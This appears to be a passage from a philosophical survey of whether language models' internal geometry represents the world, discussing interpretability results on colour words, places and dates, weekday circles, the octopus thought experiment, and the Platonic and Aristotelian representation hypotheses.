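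This result resembles Newman's objection to Russell. A mapping chosen for the purpose makes an untrained network match an algorithm, just as a relation chosen for the purpose made even the scrambled voltages match the order of the temperatures. The new result is more troubling in one respect. The reply to Newman was that a system must use the structure, and interventions were supposed to test for use. Here, interventions change the network's answers just as the algorithm predicts, although the network had learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues compare the result to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs any program.

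### Restricting the mapping

The simplest reply is to allow only linear mappings. Data from Sutter and colleagues give this some support. In a language model with 410 million parameters, flexible mappings matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, whereas linear ones improved roughly as the model's ability did. But linear mappings sometimes did better than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

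Networks are also not guaranteed to store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use the length of a vector to record a symbol's position. Whether a code is linear also depends on the property in question. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. It is a nonlinear code for distance but a linear code for distance squared, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. Similarly, the code for the Othello board was nonlinear under one set of labels and linear under another. *Parasite Features* finds spurious pathways even with some linear mappings, while pure rotations, the strictest linear mappings, fail on harder tasks.

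A different restriction concerns location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under every matching intervention without this determining where each variable is in the network. It therefore requires each concept to have its own block of learned coordinates, so that changing the block changes that concept. This makes the claim more specific. But Sutter and colleagues also required separate blocks, after their mapping had rearranged the activation, so separate blocks are not enough if any rearrangement is allowed.

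The most promising restriction is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with other names. Geiger and colleagues base their reply on results like this. They are willing to say that a network implements any algorithm that some mapping fits, but they think saying so explains little unless it predicts what the network will do next. If a child compares pairs by checking each for sameness, the child should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down. Likewise, if a model checks whether a price lies between two limits, the variable that researchers found using prices in one currency should still be there when the prices are in another.

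This test resembles the requirement that truth probes still work on negated sentences, but it applies to what the network does as well as to what a probe can read. A mapping that only stores the answers for its training inputs will fail on new ones. If a mapping keeps working, it must have captured something common to how the network processes the old and new inputs, which is better evidence of use than a perfect score on the old inputs alone.

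## Whether the geometry of language models resembles the world

Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves, which determine the board exactly, while text determines far less about the world. Even so, language models' activations for colour words, place names and days of the week are arranged in ways that match colours, places and the calendar. Most of the researchers who found these matches only measured them, but a few also changed the activations to test whether the model uses the arrangement.

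### Colour words and colours

Hume thought that someone born blind has no ideas of colour. A language model that learns only from text is in a similar position. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether such models still place colour words in the right relations to one another. They represented the colours in CIELAB, a system of three coordinates (lightness, red versus green, blue versus yellow) in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. In an earlier survey, 51 people had named 330 colour samples. The researchers located each of the 18 most common colour words, such as "violet", by averaging the coordinates of the samples that people had given that name.

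They then put each word into the same set of sentences, such as "the skirt is violet", averaged the resulting activations, and compared tables of similarities, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues did for brains. They defined the similarity of two colours at a distance *d* as

exp(−0.001 × *d*²).

The similarity score for two colours is 0.90 at a distance of 10 but only 0.03 at a distance of 60, because beyond a certain point colours look entirely different. Eighteen colour words make 153 pairs. In BERT's best layer, the correlation (Kendall's τ) between the table of colour similarities and the table of word similarities was 0.24. If you pick two pairs of colours at random, the tables therefore agree about 62% of the time on which pair is more alike, compared with 50% by chance. Shuffling the colours removed the match.

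The match is real but modest. FastText, a much simpler method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that usually surround it, did almost as well, with a score of 0.23. Words that often occur in set phrases, as "red" does in "Red Army", matched the colours less well. Both results suggest that the structure comes from how people use colour words. Abdou and colleagues also cite research in which people blind from birth understood very well which colours are similar. At least the relations among colours, then, can be learned from language, though Hume could reply that knowing violet is close to purple is different from having an idea of violet.

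Abdou and colleagues did not change any activations, so their study leaves open whether the models use these relations for anything.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map inside the Llama-2 models. They ran tens of thousands of names through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude, or each person's or work's date, from the activation at the end of the name. The table gives results for the largest model. R² is the share of variation in the true values that the predictions account for. For each name, the error is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is, so guessing would give 0.5.

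| Names | Example | R² | Error | Error when the probe's training left out the whole region or period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | Caspian Sea | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | Fenway Park | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | Borden Avenue Bridge | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Cleopatra | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Stephen King's *It* | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |

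The last column addresses a problem that Gurnee and Tegmark raised. Suppose the model stores only which country each place is in. A probe could give "in France" a weight of 46 and "in Japan" a weight of 36, and so predict latitudes fairly well. The map would then be in the probe, which learned it from the correct answers, rather than in the model. Such a probe could not place a country that was missing from its training. The actual probes did worse on missing countries but much better than chance, usually getting the country's direction right but its exact position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for a map, because the model might store membership of larger regions instead. The evidence for dates is better, since leaving out a whole century hardly affected the error.

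They also fixed one neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model at a series of values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19…". The predicted decade changed in all three cases. Setting another neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases like "one of the oldest cities in". These neurons clearly affect what the model writes about times and places, but the experiments did not alter the distances between the model's representations of places.

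Williams describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that came closer to doing so. They trained similar probes on two other language models, then pushed a city's activation towards or away from the point that the probe associated with the city's true coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing it closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

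### Days of the week on a circle

The days of the week are a good test of structure because they repeat. Sunday comes just before Monday, so their order fits on a circle but not on a straight line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the seven days arranged in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

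A circle is also convenient for calculation. If Monday is at 0° and each day is a step of 360°/7, or about 51.4°, then Saturday is at 257°. Three more steps lead to 411°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 51°, which is Tuesday's position, so three days after Saturday is Tuesday.

Engels and colleagues gave models all 49 problems of the form "Two days from Monday is", with durations of one to seven days. Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. GPT-2 solved only 8, about as many as guessing would, even though it also represents the days of the week in a circle. A model can therefore have the right structure without being able to use it for the obvious task.

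For the two models that could do the task, the researchers tested use directly. They replaced the activation's position on the circle with the point for another day,

(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7)), where *k* is the number of the day,

and set everything else in the activation to its average over all the problems. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. Those two numbers therefore carry nearly everything about the day that the model needs for this task.

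This is much stronger evidence than a measured match, but it does not quite show that the model uses the circular shape itself. As with the greenhouse controllers, the telling test is to try a value between the usual ones, here by setting the activation between two days.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early activation in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models around the weekday circle in equal steps. They recorded the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect barely changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays, so the response looked like a staircase with seven steps.

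Gupta and colleagues also tested whether points between the days on the circle represent times of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves the activation for Monday towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous scale. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day barely affected the hour the model predicted after text such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". A change of the same size along a direction that separates late from early shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore has usable information about the time of day, but does not represent it on the circle.

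The weekday activations therefore behave like seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. Their order around the ring could still matter, because counting forward from Monday takes only whole-day steps. But a model could also have learned each of the 49 answers separately, and experiments so far haven't ruled this out. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Feucht and colleagues in which a model's activations for a repeating concept formed a circle, but the model did not use the circle for the calculation.

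### Counting characters and comparing temperatures

Counting is the case closest to greenhouse controller B, which subtracts one voltage from another. When text has lines of a fixed width, a model has to compare the number of characters already on the line with the number that fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied the geometry of such a task in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). According to *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026), Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that align two distant curved sets of activations before comparing them. If so, later processing responds to how positions on one curve relate to positions on the other, which is what using a structure requires. But the characters are part of the text, so the geometry matches something the model deals with directly, not the world the text describes.

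Cowley and colleagues tested whether language models often arrange distant subjects in similar ways. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, they found a direction for each of 18 words for forms of water, from "ice" to "boiling water", and for every temperature from −20 to 110 °C. They checked each direction by steering the model with it and seeing whether the model wrote about the matching form of water or temperature. They then subtracted one direction from another to get what they call a move. For example, the move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 to 100 °C.

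The 49 moves among the water words form 1,176 pairs. The researchers measured how similar the two moves in each pair were, then did the same for the corresponding temperature moves. The two sets of similarities had a rank correlation of 0.62. When the researchers shuffled the words, the correlation averaged 0.31 and exceeded 0.41 in only 5% of shuffles. The average was above zero because moves that share an endpoint are alike however the words are paired. The model therefore arranges the two subjects similarly, but it has no single direction for "warmer" that both share, since a water move and its matching temperature move pointed in almost unrelated directions. Cowley and colleagues found the same kind of match between words for argument and words for war, and between words for ideas and words for food.

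This is Shepard and Chipman's second-order isomorphism, but it holds between two parts of one model. Cowley and colleagues suggest that such arrangements let the model compare the two subjects with a simple calculation. To confirm this, someone would have to distort one arrangement and see whether the model became worse at, say, judging the temperature of slush.

### A match with the world or a match with text

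Williams points out that a model's activations can match something in the world without the model representing it. The match could be a coincidence. This is unlikely for colours and water, where the real pairing did much better than shuffled ones.

The match could also be a by-product of learning from text. People mention violet and purple in similar contexts because the colours are similar, so the statistics of text partly match the structure of colour. A model that matches those statistics will also match the colours, even if only the match with the text helps it perform any task. FastText's score shows how much of the colour structure is available this way. Gupta and colleagues also cite two studies from 2026 in which regularities in the data alone could produce geometry like the weekday circle.

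A model that learns geography from text may still represent more than text, just as a student who learns it from books can know where Warsaw is. On Williams's view, the activations get their content from whichever match the model exploits.

Williams finds some evidence that models respond to relations between activations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that when a language model answers a question about a capital city, certain layers add a particular vector to the activation, after which the model's answer changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to say "China" could produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding the vector is only part of the mechanism. But the result suggests that the offset between the activations for a country and its capital affects the model's later processing, unlike the chance differences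 in colour among someone's neurons.

### The octopus

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns, and by listening it eventually learns to predict how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself.

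Bender and Koller argued that the octopus doesn't understand its replies, even if they are convincing. The islander uses "coconut" to talk about coconuts, but the octopus has never encountered one and has nothing to connect the signal for the word with the fruit. Bender and Koller thought a language model trained only on text was in the same position.

If a state can represent only what causes it, the argument is strong. A defender of the causal view could say that coconuts affect the octopus indirectly, because people tend to say "coconut" when there are coconuts around. Williams replies that this link is weak, because people constantly talk about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional. Structural resemblance seems to avoid the problem, since the pattern among the octopus's states might match the pattern among things on the island without any direct contact. But if a structural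 match counts only when it helps with a task, the problem remains, because the octopus's only task seems to be sending plausible signals, and coconuts themselves don't affect whether it succeeds.

### What counts as success for a model that only writes

Williams answers that a system whose only input and output is text can still have a task that concerns the world. Following Shea, he takes a system's tasks to depend on which outcomes shaped its behaviour, so identifying a language model's tasks requires looking at its training.

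The first stage of training, pretraining, rewards the model only for giving a high probability to the next word in existing texts. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the model towards answers that this network scores highly. If the people prefer true answers, then truth helped shape the model.

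Williams illustrates the difference between predicting text and giving true answers by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people have heard about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has succeeded at the pretraining task, because that is the most likely next word, but it has failed if its task is to give true answers.

Even a model with only pretraining might represent the world as a step towards predicting text. To continue a story whose narrator is bad at geography, it could start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. Or it could rely on which names usually occur together, without using anything that corresponds to the real capitals. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. People may mention Sydney with Australia more often than they mention Canberra, so the pattern in text may differ from the political facts. Researchers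 could adjust a model's activations to fit one pattern more closely, then the other, and compare the effects on its performance. Chen and colleagues altered only the match with geography, and scored their models on true answers even though the models had learned only to predict text.

One weakness of the argument about human feedback is that the people who compare answers can reward only what they believe, so they would reward a false but widely believed answer as much as a true one. The model's task could then be to say what people find convincing. This is the disjunction problem again, with the raters' beliefs rather than a dark night as the source of error. Checking answers against reliable sources would help, as would training on tasks where mistakes have consequences regardless of what anyone believes.

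### Models that see and act

Many current models do such tasks. They take images as well as text, and they act through tools such as web browsers. Williams mentions SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model directs a robot. When told that someone has spilled a drink, the model works out that the robot should find a sponge, pick it up and take it to the spill. If there is no sponge where the robot reaches, the plan fails, however plausible it sounded.

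Bender and Koller's argument, in its original form, does not apply to such a system, because an octopus with a camera and an arm has encountered coconuts and can fail to pick one up. But the argument still applies to particular states within the system. Suppose a robot's model can tell sponges from cups by sight but learned everything it knows about Poland from text. Its success with sponges is not evidence of what its activations for "Warsaw" represent. On Williams's account, using a tool is also not enough if the results never affected the model's training, because they then played no part in shaping its behaviour.

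Training on images does not automatically improve the match either. In a preliminary experiment, Abdou and colleagues tested two models that had learned from pictures or video as well as text, and their results for colour were much the same as those of text-only models. Those were small models from 2019, and larger ones may differ. But a model trained on photographs could match the statistics of photographs, in which cows are usually on grass, as well as the world itself, so it would still be unclear which match the model uses.

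### The claim that networks converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued for the much broader claim that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Their evidence comes from comparing networks with one another, including language models with models that process images.

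One way to do this is kernel alignment. Researchers show both networks the same *n* items, for instance by giving one a set of photographs and the other their captions. For each network they subtract the average activation and make a table, or kernel, of how similar the activations are for every pair of items. If *K* and *L* are the two tables, the alignment is

Σ *KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *Kᵢⱼ*² × Σ *Lᵢⱼ*²),

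where the sums cover all pairs. The score is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale. A second method looks only at neighbours. It lists the ten items closest to each item in each network and calculates what share of them the lists have in common. Both scores increased as the language models became more capable.

If this result holds, it bears on Williams's worry about by-products. Some of the image networks were trained without any text. If a language model's geometry increasingly matches theirs, the match can't come from the statistics of text alone. The obvious explanation is that the photographs and the captions are about the same things.

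### What remains after correction

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width, the number of values in each activation. Two unrelated sets of activations have some similarity by chance, and for kernel alignment this chance similarity grows with width. For random activations of width *d* on *n* items, the expected score is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items and a width of 4,096, two networks with nothing in common would score about 0.8.

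Network depth also affects similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks provide more comparisons, so their highest score tends to be higher by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They paired the photographs with the wrong captions, repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, and did this 200 times. Then they found the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, and rescaled the real score *s* to

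(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ),

or to zero if *s* was below τ. With τ at 0.8, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

They applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models. The correction lowered the correlation between kernel alignment and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the alignment scores no longer rose systematically with size. The neighbour score hardly changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap between lists of ten neighbours among 1,024 items is only about 1%, whatever the width.

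Two networks can agree on which items are nearest neighbours and still differ in their overall layout. Suppose one network places a cat and a dog at 0 and 1 on a line, a car and a lorry at 10 and 11, and an apple and a pear at 50 and 51. Another swaps the vehicles and the fruit. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but animals are closer to vehicles in the first and closer to fruit in the second. Gröger and colleagues propose that networks converge on which things are near which, but not on the distances or the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks that agreed on everything would also agree on neighbours.

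Later papers take a similar view. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the possible kinds of agreement by strength and note that Huh and colleagues claimed the strongest kind but relied on evidence for one of the weakest. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is still no consensus on what the networks are supposed to converge to.

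### Agreement and content

Agreement about neighbours can still be informative. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a study by Schnaus and colleagues that tried to match a language model's words with an image model's pictures using only the relations within each model, without any examples of correct pairs. In the best cases, the method matched all ten of ten categories correctly. A classifier built on the same idea correctly labelled 51.1% of a standard set of small pictures, when guessing would give 10%. Structure alone can therefore identify many of the correspondences between vehicles in two systems. This weakens the objection that structure always leaves the pairing open, although a good pairing does not show that either model uses it.

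Ramidi and Scharp accept that different networks share a structure but reject the Platonic explanation. The structure might come from the algorithms that produce the activations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. People choose what to photograph and what to write about according to the same interests. A network trained on the records of a very different creature might group things differently.

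Landau and Keren object that alignment does not determine what the networks represent. They allow that Huh and colleagues can be read as claiming only that networks come to share a statistical model of their data. Measurements could support that claim about structure. The claim that networks increasingly represent reality itself requires more than a table of similarities, because such a table can't be used to tell a correct representation from an error or from something that merely correlates with the truth. They recommend studying what the activations do in particular tasks and which parts of the network use them.

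Suppose an image network and a language model both learned from examples in which cows always appeared on grass. Their alignment might increase with training, but if neither could tell a cow from any other animal on grass, both would mistake a horse in a field for a cow.
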